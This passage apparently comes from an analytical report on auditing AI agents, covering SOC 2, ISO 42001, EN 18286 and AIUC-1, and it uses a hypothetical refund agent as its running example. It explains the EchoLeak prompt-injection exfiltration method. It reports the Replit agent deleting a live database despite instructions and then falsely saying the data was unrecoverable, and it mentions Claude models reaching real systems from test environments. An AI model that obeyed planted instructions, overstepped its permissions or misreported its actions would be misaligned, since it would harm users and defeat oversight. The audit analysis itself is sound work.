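The people making these complaints compete with the cheap firms. One of them, Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, spoke of "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized firms. The article has no estimate of how many reports are poor. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. That is a fair point for a start-up with twelve employees, which can't pay what a bank's supplier pays and whose systems may take much less time to examine. But template reports are still a problem, because even quick audits of simple systems should produce different reports for different companies.

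### The Delve allegations

Seven weeks later, an anonymous author accused one of these software vendors, Delve, of fraud. Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, had founded the company to automate compliance work, and investors had valued it at $300 million. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, identifies the accuser as a former Delve client who writes under the name DeepDelver.

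DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that the firms signing the reports were "certification mills" in India operating through American shell companies. Delve also allegedly skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, noted that the accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and that companies that had relied on flawed certifications might face the legal consequences themselves. The Tech reported that some of Delve's clients handled American patients' health data.

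Delve denied all of this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve doesn't issue compliance reports and only helps customers meet the requirements. In a later statement, Delve added that independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports and certificates. The company accused DeepDelver of using fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", and said that policy templates were standard across every compliance platform. The founders called the posts a cyberattack and a smear campaign.

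Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, still removed it from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to competitors. In early April, Delve said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

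Delve admitted to growing too fast, which isn't fraud, and neither the anonymous posts nor the loss of customers proves that anybody fabricated evidence. But by removing audit firms as substandard, Delve conceded that some firms in its network weren't good enough. This weakens its first defence, that the auditors were independent, since that claim offers little reassurance to a customer whose software vendor supplied the auditor.

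The dispute over templates is easier to settle in principle. Two companies can reasonably start from the same written password policy, but their risk assessments should differ if one stores medical records and the other sells a writing tool. An auditor who tested both should also have different samples and different records of the results. The shop's owner can do a simple version of this check by looking for the refund tool in the refund agent's SOC 2 report. If neither the system description nor the tests mention it, the report may be generic enough to fit any software company.

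### When the seller chooses and pays the auditor

The refund agent's seller chooses and pays the SOC 2 auditor, but a shop that relies on the report bears the loss if the audit was poor. The seller usually wants a clean report at a low price, and may switch auditors the next year if the current one causes trouble. Edelman found a similar weakness in trust seals, where the certifier earned a fee for approving a site and nothing for rejecting it. A SOC 2 auditor's fee doesn't depend on its opinion, but the wish to keep a client can also push it toward a favorable one.

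A reputation for strictness should help an auditor attract careful clients, but only if buyers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. That is hard with SOC 2 because the reports aren't public. A shop owner might see one report from an auditor and never learn that the auditor's other clients received identical text.

A software vendor involved in an audit has its own interests. *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence. An auditor might depend on one vendor for most of its clients, or agree to finish every audit within a time set by the vendor. Some vendors sell the software and the audit as a package and set the price of both. The AICPA's code of conduct requires the auditor to set the audit fee, and independence may suffer if someone else effectively controls it.

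Some contract terms can interfere with the audit evidence. An auditor may have to pay the vendor for access to records needed in the audit, or may have signed a promise not to disparage the vendor. Suppose the vendor's software reports that the company selling the refund agent closed every departing employee's account on time, but the auditor finds that the software never checked one of the company's systems. The auditor has to tell the company, and a broad non-disparagement clause could discourage that. The article advises auditors to decline or end an engagement if an arrangement would prevent them from following professional standards. It also warns against advertising a "100% pass rate", which is hard to reconcile with an independent examination.

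The accounting profession's main check on this is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its completed work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A template report can look respectable on its own. If a firm's deadlines seem unreasonable or reviewers see other warning signs, they may now select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

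If the comparison shows that the firm didn't fit its work to each client, the reviewer will probably classify the audits as "nonconforming", meaning they materially broke professional standards. The firm may then get a poor review and have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider examine its completed audits. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of such reviews early in the process from June 1, and its specialists re-check some reviewers' conclusions.

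This is a sensible response to copied reports, and it lets reviewers make a comparison that buyers can't. But a shop owner may rely on a bad report for a year or more before a reviewer opens the file. Peer review also tests whether the auditor followed the standards, so it won't help much if the seller chose a narrow scope and the auditor examined it competently.

For ISO 27001, accreditation does a similar job. The accreditation body watches some of a certifier's audits, and the rules forbid the certifier from selling consultancy on management systems, so it shouldn't be approving its own advice. But companies can buy certificates from unaccredited certifiers, and one of the allegations against Delve, as Inc. summarised it, was that unaccredited overseas firms did the certifying. Their customers therefore have to check whether the certifier is accredited, as well as checking the certificate.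 Even an accredited certifier gets its fees from the companies it certifies.

Under FedRAMP, the seller hires an assessor to gather evidence, but FedRAMP's own reviewers and then each agency can also look at it, and the seller doesn't pay them. This makes it harder for a copied report to get through.

### Agent failures at audited companies

Individual incidents can show that an agent can fail at a company with good security paperwork, but not how often this happens. Large suppliers are likely to have audits, more customers and more attention from security researchers, so many known incidents will involve them. Estimating a rate would require the number of agents with and without audits, how much work each did, and how often each failed. An incident counts against an audit only if the audit's scope and dates covered the product that failed.

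In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, the instructions could make it put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

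Microsoft has had its office cloud services audited under SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for years. A customer who wanted to know whether an auditor had missed EchoLeak would first have to check whether the report for early 2025 covered Copilot. If it did, the auditor could have inspected the filter meant to catch planted instructions and the list of web addresses from which Copilot could load images. Both controls existed, and a sample of their settings could easily have passed the audit. The researchers worded their email so that the filter didn't recognise it, and they sent the image request through a Microsoft service that the list allowed. Finding this weakness took people who were trying to steal data through Copilot. A penetration test could have included such an attempt, but only if somebody had told the testers to attack the assistant as well as the servers.

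Ordinary controls might have done more in the case of Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application when the agent deleted its live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

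Replit's FedRAMP listing dates from the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the incident, so it has no bearing on what happened. A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate would be relevant only if it was in force that July and covered the agent. Even then, the auditor might not have examined the affected database. An auditor would naturally apply ISO 27001's control on separating development, testing and live systems (Annex A, A.8.31) to the databases that Replit runs its own business on, but Lemkin's database belonged to an application that a customer was building. An auditor who asked what the agent could do to customers' live data might have found the missing separation without testing the model, because the fault lay in what the agent had permission to delete.

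Anthropic is the clearest example of a mismatch in scope. Its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 listings are for its commercial products, but its four cases of unauthorized access to real systems began in test environments that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet. If those environments had been in scope, an auditor could have found the mistake in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside them. That check wouldn't have predicted what the models would do with the connection, but they couldn't have reached the real systems without it.

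## What does ISO 42001 add?

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 applies ISO 27001's method to AI. To get the certificate, a company must consider how its AI systems could harm people as well as data, assign responsibility for those risks, and plan and record tests of its systems. The company chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough, so a certified company's agent may have passed a hard test or an easy one.

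ISO and IEC published ISO 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, sell or use AI. Its compulsory clauses and Annex A controls work as they do in ISO 27001. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the standard from the viewpoint of an auditor at Schellman, a firm that certifies companies against it. A company that already has ISO 27001 can reuse much of its work on risk assessment, internal audits and incident response, and combine the audits for the two standards.

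### Risks to people as well as data

Clause 6.1.2 covers the AI risk assessment. The company sets objectives for its AI, such as accuracy or fairness, and looks for risks to them. For each risk, it estimates the likelihood and the consequences for the company, individuals and society. It then prepares a treatment plan and a Statement of Applicability, as it would under ISO 27001.

An ISO 27001 auditor has only weak grounds to object if the seller ignores the refund agent's mistaken refunds. But if one of the seller's AI objectives is to pay only customers who are owed money, a mistaken refund is plainly a risk under ISO 42001.

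Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment, which has no counterpart in ISO 27001. The company has to assess how its AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It has to use the results in its risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

The impact assessment matters most for harms that cost the company nothing. Suppose the seller blocks every refund that relies on a manager's approval missing from the shop's records. This stops the customer who lied about the lamp, but also an honest customer whose refund a manager approved by phone but forgot to record. The shop keeps that customer's $90, so nobody at the shop or the seller has a financial reason to notice. A good impact assessment would estimate how many honest customers the rule affects, and cover whether a person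 reviews their cases and whether the agent more often refuses people who write poor English.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on these assessments. It covers when to carry one out, who should take part, who approves it and which sensitive uses need closer attention. It also suggests recording the system's purpose, data and model, the people it affects, its likely benefits and harms, and how it could fail or be misused. The seller could use it to describe fraud by planted email as a foreseeable misuse. But ISO 42005 is only guidance, so an auditor can't refuse a company an ISO 42001 certificate just for ignoring it.

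### The 38 controls

Annex A has 38 controls in nine areas. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a certified seller of AI voice agents, lists the areas as AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Annex B has guidance on each control.

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, applies most directly to an agent's behaviour. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, such as that the refund tool rejects a $101 refund. Validation means checking that the system suits its intended use, such as that the agent pays the right customers. The company must define and document how it will do both and set criteria for the results. The guidance suggests choosing test data that represent real use and setting acceptable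 error rates, but it doesn't specify any rates. Under A.6.2.5, the company must also make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment.

A.6.2.6 requires a documented plan for operating the system after deployment, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates. A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. The guidance on monitoring mentions some security threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though a company couldn't credibly claim that its list of threats was complete without it.

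The data controls, in A.7, cover how a company acquires and prepares data, where the data came from and whether it is good enough. These controls were probably written for companies that train models, but they also apply to data an AI system uses in operation. The refund agent's seller doesn't train the model, so the seller's main duties would concern the shop's order records, the return policy and the test emails. If a shop's order system takes two days to record a returned parcel, for example, the agent will make mistakes however good its model is.

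The A.10 controls on suppliers and customers require the company to divide responsibilities among everyone involved in the AI system and to have a process for making sure that suppliers' products fit its own approach to responsible AI. For the refund agent, the seller might have the model provider agree to give notice before changing a model, test each new version itself, and tell the shop which refunds a person should review. Under the guidance, a company should require corrective action from a supplier whose AI performs badly. A small seller has little power to make a leading AI developer retrain a model, so it may have to add its own limits or change provider.

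### What an auditor would ask the refund agent's seller for

| Document | What it would contain for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| AI policy and list of roles | Top management's commitments on AI, and the name of the person who answers for wrong refunds |
| AI risk assessment | Mistaken refunds, fraud by planted email, and record-tampering by the agent, each with a score and a treatment |
| Impact assessment | Effects on honest customers, including those the agent wrongly refuses |
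| Verification and validation plan, with results | The test emails, the acceptable number of errors, and what happened in each run |
| Monitoring plan | How the seller measures wrong refunds in live use, and when it switches the agent off |
| Data records | Where the test emails and order data came from, and how the seller checks their quality |
| Statement of intended use and division of responsibilities | What the agent may decide, and what the seller, shop and model provider each have to check |

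An ISO 27001 auditor may see related documents, such as security tests, logs and supplier contracts, but wouldn't normally ask for an error rate or an analysis of customers the agent treats unfairly. The shop's owner could ask the seller for the same documents. The validation results would be the most useful of them, since they come closest to measuring what the agent does.

### The standard sets no pass mark

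No clause or control in ISO 42001 sets a maximum error rate for an AI system or a minimum number of tests. A company can therefore set a weak test, pass it and conform. (AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, does require tests of the agent.)

Consider two sellers of refund agents. The careful one sends its agent 500 fraudulent emails before each release and allows at most two undeserved refunds. The careless one sends 20 and allows at most four. Both have defined a measure, documented it and set a criterion. Now suppose the careless seller's agent falls for 30% of such emails. Its chance of passing the 20-email test is the chance of four or fewer failures,

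Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20 − k) ≈ 24%.

If the seller can repeat the test with new emails until the agent passes, the agent has about a 74% chance of passing within five attempts. It would have almost no chance of passing the careful seller's test.

The careful seller can even do worse in the audit than the careless one. If its agent pays three of the 500 fraudsters, an error rate of 0.6%, and the seller releases it anyway, the auditor can record a nonconformity because the seller broke its own rule. The careless seller's agent could pay four of 20, or 20%, and still meet that seller's criterion. This gives a company that wants an easy audit a reason to set weak criteria.

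If the seller's own risk assessment rates fraud as serious, a good auditor can argue that a test with 20 emails doesn't adequately treat that risk. But the seller could respond by giving fraud a lower score, as it could under ISO 27001. ISO 42001 also requires a company to revisit treatments that don't work, so a run of fraudulent refunds in live use should lead to a better test.

### Who audits, and for how long

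The audit follows the same three-year cycle as ISO 27001. Sigman puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at one to three weeks, depending on the scope. A single auditor who spent three full weeks on the controls alone would have about three hours for each. In that time, the auditor could read a test plan and its results and question the engineer who ran the tests, but could not design and run new ones.

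Buyers also need to know whether the certifier is competent to judge AI. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to have the first certificate before the standard's final draft was officially out, which caused confusion about what an accredited certificate was. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is meant to make certifiers more consistent. It supplements the general rules for certification bodies with requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits. Accreditation is still spreading. According to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, the British accreditation body approved its first ISO 42001 certifier, BSI, only in January 2026.

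A certifier that meets ISO 42006 should be better at spotting a poor test plan. But it still has to judge the company against ISO 42001, so it can't impose a maximum error rate that the standard doesn't set.

### Which AI developers hold the certificate?

Bologa names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO 42001 certificates. The certificates differ a good deal in scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives the scopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates from an international register. The details for IBM come from *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist), and those for the cloud companies come from announcements by AWS and Microsoft.

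| Company | What the certificate covers | Model development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models, their deployments, and supporting research and development | Yes |
| OpenAI | Development and deployment of its models and products | Yes |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models | Apparently, for this family |
| AWS | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Not mentioned |
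| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models on Azure; Security Copilot; Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Not mentioned |
| Google Cloud | Parts of its AI operations | Unclear |

The two leading independent developers therefore have certificates that cover model development as well as products. This is broader than Anthropic's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 listings, which cover its commercial products. If a shop's agent runs on Claude or GPT, an auditor has examined how the provider manages the risks of building the model. The seller's own SOC 2 report may not cover this.

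Buyers can't find out much more than that. According to Bodkin and colleagues, both companies keep their Statements of Applicability private, so outsiders can't see which of the 38 controls either one left out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows the certificate without its scope. OpenAI's table of audited products has columns for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 but not ISO 42001, so customers can't use it to confirm that the certificate covers Codex. Microsoft is more open about Microsoft 365 Copilot, since it offers both the certificate and the audit report through its customer portal.

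A seller that builds on other companies' models can get certified too. In October 2025 the certifier A-LIGN (2025) issued a certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells office automation software. The scope includes "AI Agent based automation products" and third-party models accessed through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds. The refund agent's seller could use similar wording. A shop owner should read such wording as covering how the seller manages those models, since A-LIGN would have had no reason to examine how other companies trained them.

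### Is it worth certifying a process?

The best reason for the standard is that many failures begin because nobody was responsible for asking a particular question. If the seller has to name a person who is accountable for wrong refunds, that person has a reason to find out how many there are. If it has to keep test results, an engineer can compare this month's model with last month's, and a court or a shop owner can later find out what the seller knew. A small company that has never measured its agent's error rate may learn something from having to decide what rate is acceptable.

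Companies also find the structure convenient. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards "gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". Customers push for certification too. Sigman says Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. That demand may be the main reason many sellers get certified, but even those sellers have to write an impact assessment.

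Bodkin and colleagues point out that an ISO 42001 audit checks whether management processes exist but doesn't address whether staff understand what they are building. They report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An engineer could follow every step of the approval process and still be unable to explain the AI-written change they approved. The standard requires competent staff, but an auditor can check competence from training records and job histories, which don't show whether the engineer understood that particular change.

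Descriptions of the certificate can also suggest more than an auditor established. Anthropic (2025) announced that its certification provided independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The auditor could confirm that Anthropic had procedures for such testing and followed them. The evidence on whether Claude behaves as intended is in the test results, which Anthropic publishes in its system cards and which have included failures. Bologa writes that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

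Clean audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. IBM completed its certification in under three months with no nonconformities, and AWS had no findings in its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Both companies may well have excellent AI governance, but they would also have had clean audits if their internal criteria were easy to meet, and neither announcement gives them.

The commercial relationship between auditor and client is another reason for caution. Schellman certified Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM, and in IBM's announcement Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, called her firm "proud to be IBM's partner on this journey". A buyer would have more confidence if the auditor's public comments sounded less like the client's marketing. However, accreditation rules are meant to keep such friendliness from affecting audits, and auditing several leading developers could help Schellman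 recognise weak practice.

Anthropic had held its ISO 42001 certificate for more than a year when it found that Claude models had reached real systems from test environments wrongly connected to the internet. The certificate covered those environments if they count as research and development supporting Anthropic's products. An auditor sampling test records might still have found the records complete without checking whether the environments could reach the internet. The standard requires a company to find the causes of a nonconformity and check for similar ones elsewhere, which resembles Anthropic's later search of its transcripts. But that search shouldn't be credited to the certificate, because Anthropic had ample reason to do it anyway.

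On balance, an ISO 42001 certificate is moderate evidence that a seller has thought about how its agent could fail, but weak evidence that the agent rarely fails. The certificate is more useful when the seller also shares its test plan and results, because the buyer can then judge for itself the pass mark that the auditor had to accept.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard for this, although their agreements with ISO would have let them adopt ISO 42001 in full. According to the Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, ISO 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but its "goals and definitions are not aligned" with what the Act requires.

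The mismatch arises because ISO 42001 lets a company pursue its own objectives and accept whatever risks its management approves. The AI Act is a product safety law, so each system has to meet legal requirements when it goes on the market, whatever risk the provider is willing to take. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of the new standard, therefore defines quality as compliance with the Act, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It also covers monitoring products after sale, reporting serious incidents and controlling changes to AI systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, while ISO 42001 only requires a company to determine whether such bans apply to it.

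Certifiers sometimes emphasize how well ISO 42001 fits the EU AI Act. A-LIGN's *Preparing for EU AI Act Compliance with ISO 42001* says the standard's approach "aligns with the EU AI Act's requirements". The two do overlap, and the European draft has an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO 42001, so a certified company would have a head start. But the certificate isn't proof of compliance, and Sigman, whose firm also sells certification, says it doesn't guarantee compliance.

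CEN and CENELEC approved the new standard, EN 18286:2026, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it became applicable on October 14, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. That citation gives it legal force that ISO 42001 lacks. Authorities must presume that a provider following EN 18286 meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

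The providers who need it have some time, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, according to Bologa. The July 2026 EU law that amended the Act mentions delays in preparing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably need to comply, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

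EN 18286 is also a standard for how a company works, and it doesn't set a limit on how often an agent may be wrong. The Commission has requested separate standards on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, which could come closer to setting a pass mark for the system itself. The process for writing them is disputed. On November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for it to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

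## What changes when tests of the agent are added to SOC 2?

A SOC 2 report that includes tests of the agent gives a buyer evidence about what the agent does, as well as how its seller runs the service. The value of the test evidence depends on who chose the tests, how many the agent failed, and whether customers are using the version that was tested. For several years auditors added AI questions to SOC 2 on their own initiative. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed adding some of those questions to its criteria. It also announced a joint service with a start-up whose standard, AIUC-1, requires tests of the agent itself.

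### Auditors began by improvising

The Trust Services Criteria now in force have no requirements specific to AI, so auditors had to work out how to apply the general ones. The accounting firm Moss Adams published one approach in December 2025. According to stateofai.pages.dev's *AI and the External Audit*, Moss Adams used the processing integrity criteria to ask for records of a model's inputs, processing and outputs, and the confidentiality criteria to ask how a company governs its training data. The list in roval-ai.pages.dev's *SOC 2 for AI agents* includes how a company restricts each agent's tools (under CC6.3) and watches for prompt injection (under CC7.2). The Journal of Accountancy reported that EY wrote in-house guidance for dealing with AI at its audit clients.

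No rule required two auditors to use the same list. Two sellers of refund agents might have different auditors. One auditor asks which tools the agent can call and who holds the passwords for them. The other asks the same questions and also wants to see the alert for planted emails, records of the last ten times it went off, and the test results from the latest change of model. Both find everything in order and sign the same standard opinion. A shop owner who compares only the opinions will think the two agents have had equal scrutiny, because the difference is in the tables of tests at the back of the reports.

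Even the stricter auditor may learn little about the agent's error rate. stateofai.pages.dev tells buyers that auditors examine whether a company tested its model, not how the tests came out. This is slightly too broad, because a seller can write a pass mark into one of its controls, though the current criteria don't require it to.

Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures engagements, which suit counting better. The client and the accountant agree on specific steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. *AI Accuracy*, by Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers the service, recommends it for AI because traditional SOC reports don't validate a model's logic. For the refund agent, the steps might be to send it 500 specified emails and count the undeserved refunds. The accountant could then report that the agent paid three. The owner would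 have to decide without the accountant's help whether three is acceptable and whether the 500 emails were a good test.

### Adding criteria through "SOC 2+"

Accountants call a SOC 2 examination "SOC 2+" when it also measures the company against criteria from another source. The auditor keeps the usual system description and tests, and also gives an opinion on the added criteria. Healthcare suppliers have used SOC 2+ to cover their industry's security requirements, and cloud companies have used it to cover a list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Criteria for AI can be added in the same way, without changing SOC 2 itself.

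The added criteria have to be precise enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. "The agent is safe" is too vague. A precise enough criterion would be "Before each release the seller sends the agent at least 500 fraudulent emails, and holds the release if more than two succeed," which an auditor could check from the seller's records or by repeating a run. The "+" in SOC 2+ can stand for any set of criteria, so two clean reports can still rest on different tests. SOC 2+ would solve that problem if every buyer asked for the same added criteria.

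One candidate is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and divides responsibility for them among the model provider, the company selling the application, the customer and others. That division would help with the refund agent, where the seller, the model provider and the shop each control part of what happens. But the matrix is still a list of controls. A company can use it to show that it tests its model against attacks, but the matrix sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

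The Cloud Security Alliance publishes assessments of AI companies through a programme called STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. Level 2 adds an outside assessment and builds on an ISO 42001 certificate. Companies can also add an AIUC-1 certificate to their entries in the alliance's public registry. A listing can therefore be based on a company's own answers or on months of outside testing, and a buyer has to open the entry to find out which.

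### The AICPA's draft criteria

In late October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria for comment. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expected the new criteria to apply only to SOC 2 and its public version, SOC 3, whereas the present criteria also apply to other kinds of engagement.

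AI is added to SOC 2 through new points of focus, the examples that accompany each criterion. Umesh lists seven subjects, and the right-hand column gives examples of what the refund agent's seller might offer for each.

| Subject of the new point of focus | Possible evidence from the refund agent's seller |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The name of the person who approves a new model or new instructions |
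| Model monitoring | A weekly count of wrong refunds, and the level at which somebody switches the agent off |
| Prompt manipulation | Results from fraudulent test emails |
| Data poisoning | A record of who can edit the return policy and past cases that the agent consults |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | A line in each email telling the customer that an AI agent wrote it |
| Management of training data | Records of whether shops' emails go into training a model |
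| Risks from automated decision-making | A way for a customer whom the agent refuses to reach a person |

A seller with all seven pieces of evidence would be easier to trust than one with none. But points of focus are only guidance. If the final version keeps them that way, a seller could get a clean opinion without ever testing its agent with a fraudulent email, as long as it persuaded the auditor that its other controls met the criterion.

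Companies would have to meet the criteria themselves, including any that the AICPA adds or rewrites. People who want tests of agents to be compulsory should therefore use the consultation to ask for a criterion that requires them. It could require a company to test an AI system's behaviour before release and after each change of model, and leave the number and type of tests to the points of focus. The criterion would not set a pass mark for the tests, but a seller that did no tests would fail it.

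The new points of focus would matter even if they stayed optional. Today, an auditor who wants to see tests for prompt injection has to argue from a general criterion about spotting anomalies. Under the draft, the auditor could point to a sentence about prompt manipulation and ask what the seller does about it, and a seller whose agent reads email from strangers would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

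The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. Guides from before October 2026 that describe the AICPA as having proposed nothing on AI are out of date, but the reports buyers receive still use the old criteria. A seller whose twelve-month examination begins just before December 31, 2027 could still be giving buyers a report under the old criteria in 2029. A shop owner who doesn't want to wait can ask the seller to adopt the new criteria early.

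### A separate draft on system descriptions

In November the AICPA also proposed changes to its criteria for the system description, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026). The description criteria get less attention than the Trust Services Criteria, but they may be almost as important for AI agents, because the auditor examines the system that management describes. ContractPod Technologies' report, for example, named its model providers only in a software inventory.

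A useful description of the refund agent would identify the model and its supplier, list the tools the agent can call, explain what it may do without approval, and give the dates of any model changes during the year. The shop's owner could use this to look up the right system card, or to find out that a test result belongs to a model the seller stopped using in May, but the description would not show that the agent is safe.

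The effect of any new AICPA text about AI also depends on where the AICPA puts it. Alongside its description criteria, the AICPA publishes implementation guidance, which has much the same role as points of focus. When it last revised the documents in 2022, it changed the guidance but not the criteria, as EY noted. A requirement to name the model would have real force as a criterion, but if it were only guidance, a company could easily describe its "AI-powered service" without naming the model.

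### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 goes further than either draft by requiring tests of the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents together. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the standard is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and has more than 50 controls in six areas. The middle column of the table follows the Cloud Security Alliance, and the examples apply each area to the refund agent.

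| Area | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Policies on customer data, access to it, and leaks | The agent quotes one shop's order in an email to another shop's customer |
| Security | Adversarial tests, access controls, monitoring, defences against prompt injection | A planted sentence about a manager's approval produces a refund |
| Safety | Outside tests for harmful outputs, and human review of those that monitoring flags | The agent sends an abusive reply to an angry customer |
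| Reliability | Tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and unauthorized tool calls | The agent invents a return policy |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Nobody at the seller knows who agreed to the new model |
| Society | Safeguards against misuse of the agent, such as for cyberattacks | A customer gets the agent to write malicious code |

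Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, so two agents with the same certificate may have met different ones. All seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The nine security requirements are a mix and include outside red teaming, detection of adversarial input and prevention of unauthorized actions, according to Aguardic, a compliance-software company. A shop owner should check that the seller didn't skip any optional requirements that concern email or payments.

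Most importantly, a company can't satisfy AIUC-1 with documents alone. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the standard's security, safety and reliability areas all require adversarial testing. ISO 42001, by contrast, lets the company choose its tests.

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The first update of 2026 modified 26 requirements, about half of the total, and labelled the evidence for each as legal, technical, operational or third-party, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*. It also added requirements on suppliers, on agents' identities and permissions, and on the security of MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools (stateofai.pages.dev). In July 2026 AIUC added rules for coding agents. Separate rules make sense because an agent that writes and runs programs can do damage that a refund agent cannot.

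Frequent updates to the standard are a strength because attackers change their methods quickly. But the updates also make certificates harder to compare, because an agent certified in December 2025 and one certified in August 2026 had to meet noticeably different requirements. Most of that problem goes away if the certificate gives the version of the standard and the buyer checks it.

### How an agent gets certified

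An AIUC-1 certificate covers particular agents, so a company first decides which ones to certify. According to Schellman, companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest, meaning those that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. AIUC's team then compares the agent and its paperwork with the standard, identifies gaps and works with the company to close them. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

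AIUC then runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm gathers the audit evidence. BSI, the British certifier, describes its part as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation from AIUC, includes production code, configuration and logs in the auditor's review. Those records can show whether the agent that AIUC tested has the same prompt and tools as the one customers use. Without this check, a seller could, by accident or on purpose, submit a version that must ask a person before every refund and sell one that doesn't have to.

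The company receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge for its website, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. Buyers need the report most, although they see the badge first.

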